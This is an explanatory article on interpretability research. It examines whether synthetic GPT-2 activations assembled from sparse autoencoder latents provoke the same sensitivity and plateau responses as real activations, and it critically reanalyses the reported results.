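# Synthetic activations built from sparse autoencoder latents compared with real GPT-2 activations

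## Why test a sparse autoencoder by building artificial activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the inside of a larger one. It takes a snapshot of the larger network's internal state, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method became popular in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, because people can often name what a dictionary entry responds to.

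Researchers normally break a model's internal states down into dictionary entries. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) did the reverse. They added chosen dictionary entries together to build artificial internal states for the language model GPT-2 small, then measured whether the model responds to them as it does to the states it produces itself.

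### GPT-2 small and superposition

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word and released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, according to Hugging Face, which distributes it. The model is tiny by current standards, but interpretability researchers know it better than almost any other.

The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. Each of its twelve layers in turn computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one token position and one layer is an *activation*.

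A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model gave each feature (a property of the text it tracks) its own perpendicular direction, it could track at most 768 features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can exceed this limit when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. In one example, they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. High-dimensional spaces suit it because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The idea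 that large language models store most of their information this way is widely held but still a hypothesis.

The drawback is interference, which Elhage and colleagues describe as "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". Suppose a later layer detects a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), so one active feature produces a false reading of about 4% of full strength for an absent one. With fifteen equally strong features active, the errors partly cancel, and the typical false reading is $\sqrt{15/768}$, or about 14%.

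### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $z$ has one number for each dictionary entry, or *latent*, and that number is the latent's strength. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ of one latent, so the decoder does nothing more than a weighted sum:

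$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The decoder adds the same bias vector $b$ to every reconstruction. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the latents, which drives most strengths to exactly zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two penalties.

Decoding is easy to do by hand in three dimensions. Let the bias be $(1, 0, 2)$. Latent A has direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and strength 5, and latent B has direction $(0, 0.6, -0.8)$ and strength 2. All other latents are at zero. Then

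$$\hat{x} = (1, 0, 2) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2\,(0, 0.6, -0.8) = (4,\ 5.2,\ 0.4).$$

The same example shows interference. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.48, so if we switch B off and measure along B's direction (after subtracting the bias), we still read $5 \times 0.48 = 2.4$ from A. That is more than the 2 we would read if B were present at strength 2 and A were absent.

Giglemiani and colleagues used one of the SAEs that Bloom trained on 300 million tokens of web text for *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each of these SAEs has 32 × 768 = 24,576 latents. Theirs reconstructs the residual stream at the start of the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from zero). It explains 98.37% of the variance in the activations there with about 15 latents active at a time. When Bloom replaced the original activations with the SAE's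 reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.33.

### The bag of latents

Those numbers are good, so one might think of an activation as simply a list of latents and their strengths, with no rules about which latents go together. Giglemiani and colleagues call this the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis.

This is a strong claim, because real text can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of latents. Even leaving out the sixth or so of Bloom's latents that never fire at this layer, there are more than $10^{52}$ ways to choose 15 of them. A bag also has no rules about which latents can appear together. For example, Bloom found a latent in a neighbouring layer that fires on the token "c". A position holds one token, so we would not expect that latent to fire alongside one for a different token, but a bag could contain both.

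The hypothesis can be tested because the decoder accepts any list of strengths, including lists that no text has ever produced. An experimenter can encode a *real activation*, one that the model produced while reading text, and replace each active latent with another that is about as sparse (one that fires about as rarely across a body of text). Decoding these new latents with the original strengths gives a *synthetic activation*. If the bag-of-latents description were complete, the model should respond to the synthetic activation as it does to a real one. A different response would show that the list of sparsities and strengths leaves something out.

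Reconstruction scores can't test the bag hypothesis, which could be badly wrong even if the scores were perfect. The scores only cover lists of latents that the encoder extracted from real activations, and those lists already contain whatever structure real activations have.

A good score doesn't guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, by scattering latents densely through the whole space, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a less extreme case. They generated artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some features much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four reconstructed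 about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Bloom's SAE scores far higher than 71% on GPT-2's early layers, so the recovery figures may not carry over, but the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance and still miss most of the true features.

The test therefore has to depend on what the model does with an activation. This requires some behaviour that distinguishes real activations from other points in the same space. A candidate for this behaviour came from theoretical work on superposition.

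### Why a network should resist small errors

Storing features in superposition is one thing and computing with them is another. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how a network could do the second. In their model each feature $f_k$ is either present (1) or absent (0). The activation $a(x)$ on input $x$ represents the features with interference $\varepsilon$ if every feature has a read-off direction $r_k$ such that, for all inputs,

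$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

They then built layers that compute logical combinations, such as "feature 1 AND feature 2", for many pairs at once, using far fewer neurons than pairs. When such layers are stacked, each takes in slightly wrong values and can pass on values that are more wrong, so in the worst case the error grows exponentially with depth. For example, if every layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 2.43 after five layers, which is too large to tell whether a value should be 0 or 1.

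Their solution is to put an error correction layer after each computing layer. This layer reduces the interference in the features from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/c$, where $c$ is a large constant. The added layers make the network twice as deep as the circuit it imitates, but they keep the error bounded. The proof holds if the number of features grows no faster than roughly the 1.5th power of the number of dimensions and the incoming interference is small enough.

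This construction is hand-built for simple networks with yes-or-no features, and its guarantees hold only in the limit of very large sizes. It shows that deep computation in superposition is possible if something cleans up the noise, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 works this way. If GPT-2 does compute in superposition, though, it presumably needs some clean-up mechanism, which should be detectable from how the network responds to changes in its activations. For example, suppose a unit outputs 0 for any input below 0.5 and 1 for any input above it. Raising its input from 0 to 0.2 changes nothing downstream, but raising it past 0.5 switches the output from 0 to 1.

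### The experiments of July 2024

Stefan Heimersheim, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, with advice from Jake Mendel, one of the authors of the theory. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, made two predictions:

- **Activation plateaus.** A real activation should sit in a region where small perturbations barely affect the model's output.
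- **Sensitive directions.** A push along the direction of a feature should change the output sooner than an equally large push in a random direction.

The set-up was the same for both. The model read ten tokens of web text. Heimersheim replaced the last token's activation, just before the second layer, with a perturbed version and let the remaining layers run. To perturb the activation, he either moved it in a straight line or rotated it at constant length and recorded the angle. He then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. He also measured how far the activation after the last layer moved, using ordinary distance.

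Both experiments needed a random baseline. Heimersheim first tried uniformly random directions, but the model was much less sensitive to these, so almost anything would look special by comparison. He then drew *random activations* from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These points have the same average and spread along every direction as real activations, but no text produced them.

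For the plateau experiment, he started from both real and random activations and pushed each in random directions. From real activations, the KL divergence hardly changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. From random activations, it began to rise immediately. A 40-degree turn is large, since activations at this layer typically have a length of about 56 and the turn moves one by about 38 units. Heimersheim put the typical distance between two unrelated activations at about 50.

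In the second experiment, Heimersheim started from real activations and varied the direction. He had no trusted list of features, so he used directions from one real activation to another, which he called "poor man's feature directions". The output jumped earlier along these than along directions towards random activations, whether measured by angle or by distance. His explanation was that two real activations differ in perhaps a couple of hundred features out of some 20,000, so a push from one towards the other concentrates on those few and soon carries some of them over the threshold. A random push of the same size is spread over so many features that each one stays below the threshold.

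In a more exploratory test, he also checked whether directions towards real activations are local peaks of sensitivity. Blending such a direction with two random ones made the model less sensitive, but two random directions are a very small sample of a 768-dimensional space.

The plateau result looks solid as an observation, but Hänni and colleagues count it as only "weak evidence" for error correction, and other explanations are possible. The sensitivity result is less certain. Heimersheim lost some confidence in it within months, after Lee and Heimersheim developed a better random baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

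The July report's list of next steps began with "Test both predictions for SAE features". Heimersheim reasoned that if an SAE's latents are the features the theory describes, they should show the same signs of error correction. There should be plateaus around what he called "artificial real" activations, made by adding a few SAE features to a real activation or removing a few. He worried that an SAE might learn a concept because the concept is common in the training text, whether or not the model uses it, and a test based on the model's response could expose that.

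He took the plan to LASR Labs, a London research programme in AI safety, where he supervised a team of four: Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova, Chatrik Singh Mangat and Jett Janiak. They released their paper in September 2024 and presented it as a poster at the NeurIPS workshop Attributing Model Behavior at Scale later that year. They replaced all the active latents of a real activation at once and kept only the strengths, whereas Heimersheim had planned to add or remove a few latents.

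## Does GPT-2 respond to synthetic activations as it does to real ones?

Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's late layers change sooner when an activation moves towards another real activation than when it moves towards a random one. Giglemiani and colleagues used this difference to test synthetic activations. If a synthetic activation imitates a real one well, moving towards it should change the late layers as soon as moving towards a real one does.

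### How the sensitivity experiment works

They took 1,000 passages of ten tokens each from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 1. This is the *base* activation. For each base they picked a *target* activation and moved the base towards it in a straight line:

$$A(n) = A + 0.5\,n\,D, \qquad D = \frac{T - A}{\|T - A\|}$$

Here $A$ is the base, $T$ is the target and $n$ is the step number, from 0 to 100. The direction $D$ has length 1, so each step is 0.5 long and the whole path is 50 long, close to the typical length of an activation at this layer (about 56). Two real activations are about 40 apart on average in this experiment, so the path typically reaches a real target around step 80 and then continues past it.

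At every step they measured how far this moved the activation after the last layer, as Heimersheim had done in July. This distance usually grows slowly at first and then jumps. They call the jump a *blowup* and record its location as the *maximum slope (MS) step*, the step where the distance grows fastest. If the distance grows by 1 per step at first, by 8 at step 41 and by 2 per step after that, the MS step is 41. An early MS step means the model is sensitive to that direction.

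They used ordinary (L2) distance here because they distrusted KL divergence, which gave a step-like curve even when they perturbed the activation at the end of the model, just before it becomes a prediction. No layers remain at that point to correct errors, so KL divergence itself may produce some of the step-like shape.

Each kind of target gives 1,000 MS steps. They compared two such sets using the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of the blowups towards real targets have happened by step 45, but only 30% of those towards random targets, the gap at that step is 0.4. A KS of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. If two independent samples of 1,000 come from the same distribution, the KS is above about 0.06 only 5% of the time.

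### Three recipes for a synthetic activation

To decide how to build synthetic activations, they looked at which latents real activations contain. Among activations that the SAE reconstructs well, about 21 latents are active on average. The strongest, or *top latent*, accounts for about 49% of the total strength, and the second for only about 10%. Active latents also point in more similar directions on average than random directions would, which would have a mean cosine similarity of 0. The mean is 0.29 between pairs of active latents and 0.18 between the top latent and the others, though many pairs are close to 0.

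All three recipes encode the base activation, keep the strengths of its latents, and replace the latents themselves with others. *Synthetic-random* activations use latents picked at random. *Synthetic-baseline* activations replace each latent with one drawn from the ten closest to it in sparsity, and are the test of the bag hypothesis described earlier.

*Synthetic-structured* activations also copy some of the geometry:

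1. List the 100 latents closest in sparsity to the base's top latent, leaving out any that never fire.
2. From this list, choose the latent whose cosine similarity with the base's top latent is closest to 0.42. It becomes the new top latent, at the old one's strength.
3. For each remaining latent in the base, measure its cosine similarity with the base's top latent. Replace it with a latent that has the same similarity to the new top latent, and keep the strength.
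4. Decode the result.

The number 0.42 is the mean cosine similarity between two real activations after subtracting the SAE's decoder bias.

Suppose the base contains latents P, Q and R at strengths 30, 6 and 4, and that Q has a similarity of 0.3 to P while R has a similarity of 0. The recipe finds a P′ with a similarity of about 0.42 to P, then a Q′ and an R′ with similarities of 0.3 and 0 to P′. It doesn't control the similarity between Q′ and R′, or how sparse they are. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that the similarities between latents in their synthetic activations don't closely match those in real ones.

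In this recipe, matching Q′ and R′ to P′ copies relations between latents inside an activation. Choosing P′ for its similarity to P has a different effect. It ties the synthetic activation to the particular base from which the experiment will start, and this turns out to matter a lot.

### The main result

| Target | KS against real | Mean MS step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 41.11 | 10.40 |
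| Synthetic-structured | 0.11 | 43.48 | 12.79 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 0.28 | 49.61 | 13.25 |
| Random | 0.45 | 52.49 | 10.21 |

Blowups towards random activations come about 11 steps later than blowups towards real ones. Synthetic-baseline activations reduce that gap only slightly, while synthetic-structured activations remove most of it. The synthetic-structured activations are still distinguishable from real ones, since 0.11 is above the 0.06 threshold, but they are much closer to real ones than anything else in the table.

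Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that SAE latents carry more information about the model's computation than random directions, because even the synthetic-baseline activations did better than random ones. They also concluded that relations between latents matter. In their forum summary, they write that real activations can't be imitated by a bag of latents "with no internal structure", and they present the success of the structured recipe as evidence that geometry plays an important role.

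### How much of this is distance?

A closer target can make the blowup come earlier even if the model responds in the same way. Suppose the late layers always switch when the activation is halfway to its target. The blowup then comes at step 40 for a target 40 away and at step 46 for a target 46 away.

Giglemiani and colleagues were aware of this problem, and in an appendix they repeated the experiment with *relative* steps, each of which covers 1% of the way from base to target:

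$$A(n) = \left(1 - \frac{n}{100}\right)A + \frac{n}{100}\,T$$

Step 50 is now an equal mix of base and target, however far apart they are. The appendix also includes synthetic-random activations and a variant of the structured recipe that drops the 0.42 rule and picks the new top latent by sparsity alone. The last column below is an estimate calculated from the paper's figures.

| Target | Mean MS step, fixed | KS, fixed | Mean MS step, relative | KS, relative | Estimated distance to target |
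|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.21 | 0 | 51.65 | 0 | 40 |
| Random | 52.49 | 0.44 | 64.89 | 0.62 | 40 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.88 | 0.31 | 57.07 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.45 | 0.11 | 55.69 | 0.22 | 39 |
| Synthetic-random | 51.30 | 0.39 | 55.25 | 0.19 | 46 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 50.17 | 0.31 | 54.47 | 0.17 | 46 |

The estimates come from comparing fixed and relative steps. In the synthetic-structured row, the average blowup with fixed steps comes at step 43.45, which is $43.45 \times 0.5 = 21.7$ from the base. With relative steps, it comes 55.69% of the way to the target, so the target should be about $21.7 / 0.5569 = 39$ away. Dividing averages gives only an approximate distance, but the same calculation gives 40 for real and random targets, which matches the distance Giglemiani and colleagues state for both.

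The comparison therefore favours the structured recipe, whose targets are about 5 units closer to the base than the synthetic-baseline targets and about 7 units closer than the synthetic-random ones. With fixed steps, blowups towards structured targets come 3.2 units earlier than blowups towards baseline targets. If the baseline targets were moved in to a distance of 39 and blowups still came 57.07% of the way there, they would come at 22.3, and the gap would shrink from 3.2 to about 0.5.

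The last row of the table shows that the head start comes from the 0.42 rule, which ties the new top latent to the base. Without this rule, the recipe still copies the relations between the top latent and the others, but its targets are as far away as the synthetic-random ones, and its fixed-step KS rises from 0.11 to 0.31, the same as the synthetic baseline's. So with fixed steps, the improvement over matching sparsity came from the rule, and copying relations inside the activation added nothing measurable.

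With relative steps, the ranking largely reverses. The structured recipe still beats the baseline (0.22 against 0.27), but it does worse than the variant without the 0.42 rule (0.17) and synthetic-random activations (0.19), which follow no rules about sparsity or geometry.

In the relative-step columns, synthetic-random comes closer to real activations than either the structured or the baseline recipe. It has a lower KS, a closer mean, and a closer standard deviation (8.74, against 7.42 for real activations and about 11.3 for each of the other two). Giglemiani and colleagues write in the appendix that both recipes outperform synthetic-random with relative steps, but that is true only of the fixed-step scores. All three figures favor synthetic-random, so a misprint in one number wouldn't explain the mismatch, though an error in entering the whole row could.

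We shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.19 and 0.22. The fixed-step KS for the synthetic-baseline is 0.28 in the paper's main table and 0.31 in the appendix, which suggests that scores can move by a few hundredths between runs. Even so, the case for geometry depends on the structured recipe being clearly better than a random choice of latents, and with relative steps it isn't.

#### Which kind of step is fairer?

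Relative steps also introduce a bias. If blowups always came after a fixed length, say 20 units, the blowup would come at a smaller percentage of the way to a more distant target, so that target would look more sensitive. This bias would be largest for synthetic-random activations, which are the farthest away.

Blowups seem to occur at a more consistent point when measured as a fraction of the distance to the target than as an absolute distance. For real targets, the standard deviation is 25% of the mean with fixed steps but only 14% with relative ones. The other five kinds of target show the same pattern more weakly. Giglemiani and colleagues' explanation is that the model treats the mixture as the base plus some noise up to about 30% of the way, and as the target plus some noise from about 70%, switching somewhere in between.

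One could also defend the fixed-step result on the grounds that distance is part of what makes an activation realistic. Real activations are about 40 apart, so a bag of latents that lands 44 or 46 away is unrealistic in that respect. This counts against the bag hypothesis, but we could find it by measuring distances, without running the model. It also doesn't show that the structured recipe captures the right relations, because the recipe gets its distance from a rule about the base. Giglemiani and colleagues say that taking the template from a different real activation didn't change their results, but they give no figures and don't say whether the 0.42 rule then referred to the new template or still to the base.

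The cleanest test would use targets at equal distances, and two comparisons come close. Real and random targets are both about 40 away, and the model is clearly more sensitive to the real ones. Structured targets are about 39 away, and their blowups come at 21.7 on average, compared with 26.2 for random targets. The difference of about 1 in target distance can't explain this gap.

The first conclusion is still well supported. With relative steps, every target built from SAE latents scores between 0.17 and 0.27, while random activations score 0.62. The strict form of the bag hypothesis still fails because none of the recipes matches real activations, though part of the gap is reconstruction error (the SAE's reconstructions of real targets score 0.11 with relative steps). After controlling for distance, the MS steps provide little support for the second conclusion, that relations between latents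 explain the difference.

### Other ways to locate the blowup

Some of the curves are too irregular for a single steepest step to mean much, so Giglemiani and colleagues tried other measures. The first is based on the area under the curve, which reflects the curve's whole shape. On this measure, the structured recipe does better than the baseline with fixed steps (KS 0.09 against 0.25), but the two are about level with relative steps (0.21 against 0.22). KL divergence gives results similar to those of the main measure, with 0.13 against 0.32 for fixed steps and 0.26 against 0.32 for relative steps.

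The exception is a measure of when the curve first stops being straight, meaning that its slope has changed by more than 10% of the initial slope. Here the structured recipe still does much better than the baseline, even with relative steps (0.17 against 0.37), and the baseline does worse than random activations (0.27). This is the best remaining evidence that the structured recipe captures something beyond distance, but it is hard to interpret. Giglemiani and colleagues suspect that curves towards baseline targets start out steeper, so their slope has to change more before the change counts. They also didn't report this measure for synthetic-random activations or for the variant without the 0.42 rule, and those comparisons would show whether geometry is responsible.

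### The problem of subtracting the base

A separate objection concerns the direction of the push. Moving from $A$ towards $T$ adds some of the target, but it also removes some of the base. After travelling a distance $\alpha$ towards a target that is $d$ away, the activation is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{d}\right)A + \frac{\alpha}{d}\,T.$$

On average, about half of the base activation is gone when a blowup towards a real target occurs. The late layers might change because the model has lost information about its input, rather than because the new direction is meaningful to the model. Heimersheim touched on this in a footnote to the July report, saying that his explanation ignored the slight dampening of existing features.

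Lee and Heimersheim tested the idea by comparing two kinds of direction. A *difference* direction runs from the base to another activation, as in the experiments above. A *mixture* direction is the difference between two other activations, $T_1 - T_2$, and doesn't involve the base. They moved layer 6 activations along both kinds of direction at about 2 million token positions and averaged the resulting KL divergence.

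Difference directions changed the output more than mixture directions did, and the advantage of real activations over random ones almost disappeared with mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the subtraction had probably influenced the July result, and called the earlier baselines "flawed". In a note added to the July report in September 2024, Heimersheim wrote that these effects may largely explain the gap he had seen between real and random directions.

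In the experiment comparing synthetic and real activations, subtracting part of the base can't by itself explain the differences between targets, because every target involves the same kind of subtraction, in similar amounts. If the target is as long as the base, the part of $D$ that points straight back along the base has size $d / (2\|A\|)$. With a length of 56, that is 0.36 for a target 40 away and 0.41 for one 46 away. The more distant recipes subtract slightly more of the base, which should make their blowups come earlier, but with fixed steps they come later.

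Sharing the subtraction across conditions doesn't settle the matter, because Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap between real and random targets depends on the subtraction being there. But mixtures are also a flawed test. They contain negative amounts of the features in $T_2$, which may have no meaning in the model, and a push along $T_1 - T_2$, unlike a push towards $T$, doesn't lead towards any real activation. If the blowup marks the point where the model switches from treating the activation as $A$ to treating it as $T$, then the path has to replace $A$ with $T$, and the experiment needs the subtraction. On this reading, the experiment provides little evidence about which individual directions are features, but it can still compare one kind of target with another.

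The settings differ too. Daniel Lee's forum version of the work (2024) includes a test at layer 2 with L2 distance, which is much closer to the set-up of Giglemiani and colleagues. That test found minimal difference between the two kinds of direction, but real and random mixtures were also nearly indistinguishable. These results suggest little gap between real and random targets in early layers, yet Giglemiani and colleagues found a gap of 11 steps. The different measures may explain this, because Lee averaged the distances over all tokens, which can hide a difference in where individual curves jump.

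A later design deals with the subtraction more directly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the base activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ while keeping its length constant:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the chosen direction with its component along $a$ removed. At a given angle, the same fraction of the base therefore remains whichever direction is chosen, for example 77% at 40 degrees.

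They also use a stricter control, a *random-difference* direction, which is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired real activations. They compare it with directions built the same way from matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The control has the statistics of real activations but no shared concept, so a stronger response to the matched-pair directions is hard to attribute to those statistics.

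Testing the synthetic recipes this way would equalise the subtraction, but it would remove the structured recipe's initial advantage only if the targets were also at equal angles from the base.

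## Do synthetic activations have the robustness of real ones?

The sensitivity experiment started from real activations and used synthetic ones only as targets. Giglemiani and colleagues also started from synthetic activations and measured how much noise the model tolerates there. Heimersheim had found plateaus around real activations but not around random ones, so a good imitation of a real activation should have a plateau too.

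### Pushing away from a synthetic activation

The experiment used 1,000 runs for each of four kinds of starting activation: real, random, synthetic-baseline and synthetic-structured. Each run moved from the starting activation towards a random one, using the same fixed steps and last-layer distance measure as the sensitivity experiment. The *activation plateau (AP) step* is the first step at which this distance passed 20. A late AP step means that the late layers changed slowly, so the starting point is robust.

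Real activations were the most robust, followed by synthetic-structured and random activations, which were about equally robust, and then synthetic-baseline activations. Giglemiani and colleagues published these results as a figure, without a table of means or KS statistics, so we know the order but not the exact size of the gaps.

This order differs from the one in the sensitivity experiment, where both recipes beat random activations when the steps had a fixed length. For robustness, the structured recipe only matches random activations. The baseline recipe, which chooses latents of the right sparsity, does worse than them, even though random activations contain no information from the SAE.

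In the paper's abstract, Giglemiani and colleagues describe the plateaus around synthetic activations as "less pronounced", but in the conclusion they write that the structured activations lack the characteristic plateaus. In their forum summary, they wrote that synthetic activations "are not as robust to noise as real activations". The milder descriptions fit the evidence better, because the AP step measures how soon the late layers change and can't show that a plateau is absent.

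#### What a single threshold can miss

The start of the curve isn't actually flat, even for real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues note in an appendix that it rises in a straight line, with a slope that varies from case to case, and Daniel Lee saw the same linear start in his own experiments. This makes the AP step hard to interpret. Consider three made-up curves:

- Curve A rises by 0.5 per step and jumps at step 45. It passes 20 at step 40.
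- Curve B rises by 1 per step and also jumps at step 45. It passes 20 at step 20.
- Curve C rises by 0.5 per step and never jumps. It passes 20 at step 40.

A and B get very different scores even though their plateaus end at the same place, while C gets the same score as A despite having no jump and so no plateau edge. An early AP step could therefore mean a narrow plateau, a sloping plateau or no plateau.

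Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran into a related problem in their 2026 experiments. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones (measured by KL divergence), so some never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. They switched to a threshold set at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction in each pair. A similar adjustment for each starting point would make the GPT-2 comparison more convincing. So would measuring when the curve stops being straight for pushes that start at synthetic activations, since Giglemiani and colleagues reported this only for pushes that start at real ones.

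An activation's length could also matter. GPT-2 rescales an activation to a standard size before each block processes it, so a push of a given length has more effect on a short activation than on a long one. A sideways push of 20 turns an activation of length 56 by about 20 degrees and one of length 45 by about 24 degrees. Synthetic-baseline activations may well be shorter than real ones, because the active latents in a real activation point in fairly similar directions and so add up to a longer vector than unrelated latents would. For example, two latents at strength 10 add up to a length of 16.1 if their cosine similarity is 0.29, but only 14.1 if they are perpendicular.

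This might explain some of the baseline recipe's poor result and some of the structured recipe's advantage over it, since the structured recipe copies similarities to the top latent. It can't explain why random activations are less robust than real ones, because the two have the same mean and covariance, and therefore the same average squared length. Giglemiani and colleagues don't report the lengths of their synthetic activations, so we can't say how large the effect is.

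### Is the SAE at fault, or the choice of latents?

A synthetic activation could lack robustness for two reasons. The SAE's dictionary might be unable to express whatever gives a real activation its plateau, or the dictionary might be adequate but the recipes might combine latents that don't belong together.

Giglemiani and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using SAE reconstructions. Like a synthetic activation, a reconstruction contains only what the dictionary can express, but real text determines which latents are in it and how strong they are.

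They pushed real activations towards reconstructions of other real activations and compared the blowups with those for the originals:

| Target | Mean MS step, fixed | KS, fixed | Mean MS step, relative | KS, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.11 | 0 | 51.60 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction | 41.49 | 0.02 | 53.34 | 0.11 |
| Random | 52.49 | 0.45 | 65.01 | 0.61 |

With fixed steps, the model's response to reconstructions is indistinguishable from its response to real activations, but with relative steps it is slightly and detectably delayed. The results probably differ because the reconstructions are closer to the base (about 39, compared with 40 for the originals, using the earlier method of estimating distances), and this shorter distance hides most of the delay when the steps are fixed.

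These figures measure pushes *towards* reconstructions, so they are little evidence about plateaus. The only evidence on plateaus is one sentence in the same appendix, where Giglemiani and colleagues report that reconstructions also have them. They give no number, so we don't know whether these plateaus are as wide or as flat as those around the original activations. Still, if reconstructions have plateaus, a sum of SAE latents can have one, and the difference between synthetic and real activations comes mostly from the recipes. The recipes may also set the wrong strengths, because they give each new latent the strength of the one it replaces, which may be far from the new latent's normal strength.

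#### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with reconstructions from Bloom's SAEs and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. For comparison, he replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the predictions more at every layer, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5 in KL divergence. If the SAEs' errors were like random noise, the two replacements would have had about the same effect, so Gurnee called the errors "pathological".

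If that were the full explanation, the reconstruction control would look less reassuring. Real activations tolerate random noise well, but Gurnee's result suggests that they tolerate SAE error badly.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test and confirmed the gap, but found that much of it came from the choice of random noise. Gurnee's noise was equally likely to point in any direction, and GPT-2 is much less sensitive to such noise, as Heimersheim's July experiments also showed. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also tested noise along their mixture directions, which vary in the same way as real activations. At equal distance, this noise generally did about as much damage as the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two amounts of damage were nearly equal for SAEs with widely varying numbers of active latents.

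Reconstructions did more damage than the mixtures at some layers and less at others, and Lee and Heimersheim had no explanation for this. Their result suggests that SAE errors are fairly typical of errors along directions in which activations normally vary, though these errors still do damage.

They also pushed layer 6 activations in the direction of the SAE's error, far beyond the reconstruction. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first, then rose roughly linearly. This fits the idea that a reconstruction often lies on the same plateau as the original, a little off centre. Because the plateau slopes, an off-centre point would change the output somewhat, as Gurnee found, but could still behave like a real activation when pushed. However, KL divergence can produce a flat start by itself, so this is weaker evidence than an L2 distance curve would be.

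Together, these results support Giglemiani and colleagues' conclusion that reconstruction error plays a small part and the choice of latents matters more. How much we can learn about the latents from the missing plateau depends on what a plateau is.

### What a plateau may be

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who include several of the same researchers, also studied plateaus in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved gradually between the activations of two prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how far the last layer's activations moved from their starting point. One pair of prompts differed only in their endings, "was very" and "was in", which call for different continuations. The last layer's activations changed little at first, then jumped and levelled off again. For another pair, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and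 "a cloud of dust", they changed at a nearly constant rate.

Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a division of activation space into *stable regions*, where prompts with similar meanings share a region and sharp boundaries separate prompts with different meanings. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they found that the boundaries were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and with model size. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

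The plateaus are also large. The tested models contain many gates, which are units that switch on when their input is positive and off when it is negative. Between two prompts with different meanings, hundreds or thousands of gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer switched, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary. A plateau is therefore much larger than the space between one gate switching and the next.

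If training creates these regions, a synthetic activation may not lie well inside one. It may combine latents that no text would activate together, and land near a boundary or in a part of the space that training never shaped.

#### How the layers build plateaus

In 2025, Heimersheim and Matthew Shinkle traced the origin of plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They moved between the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper.

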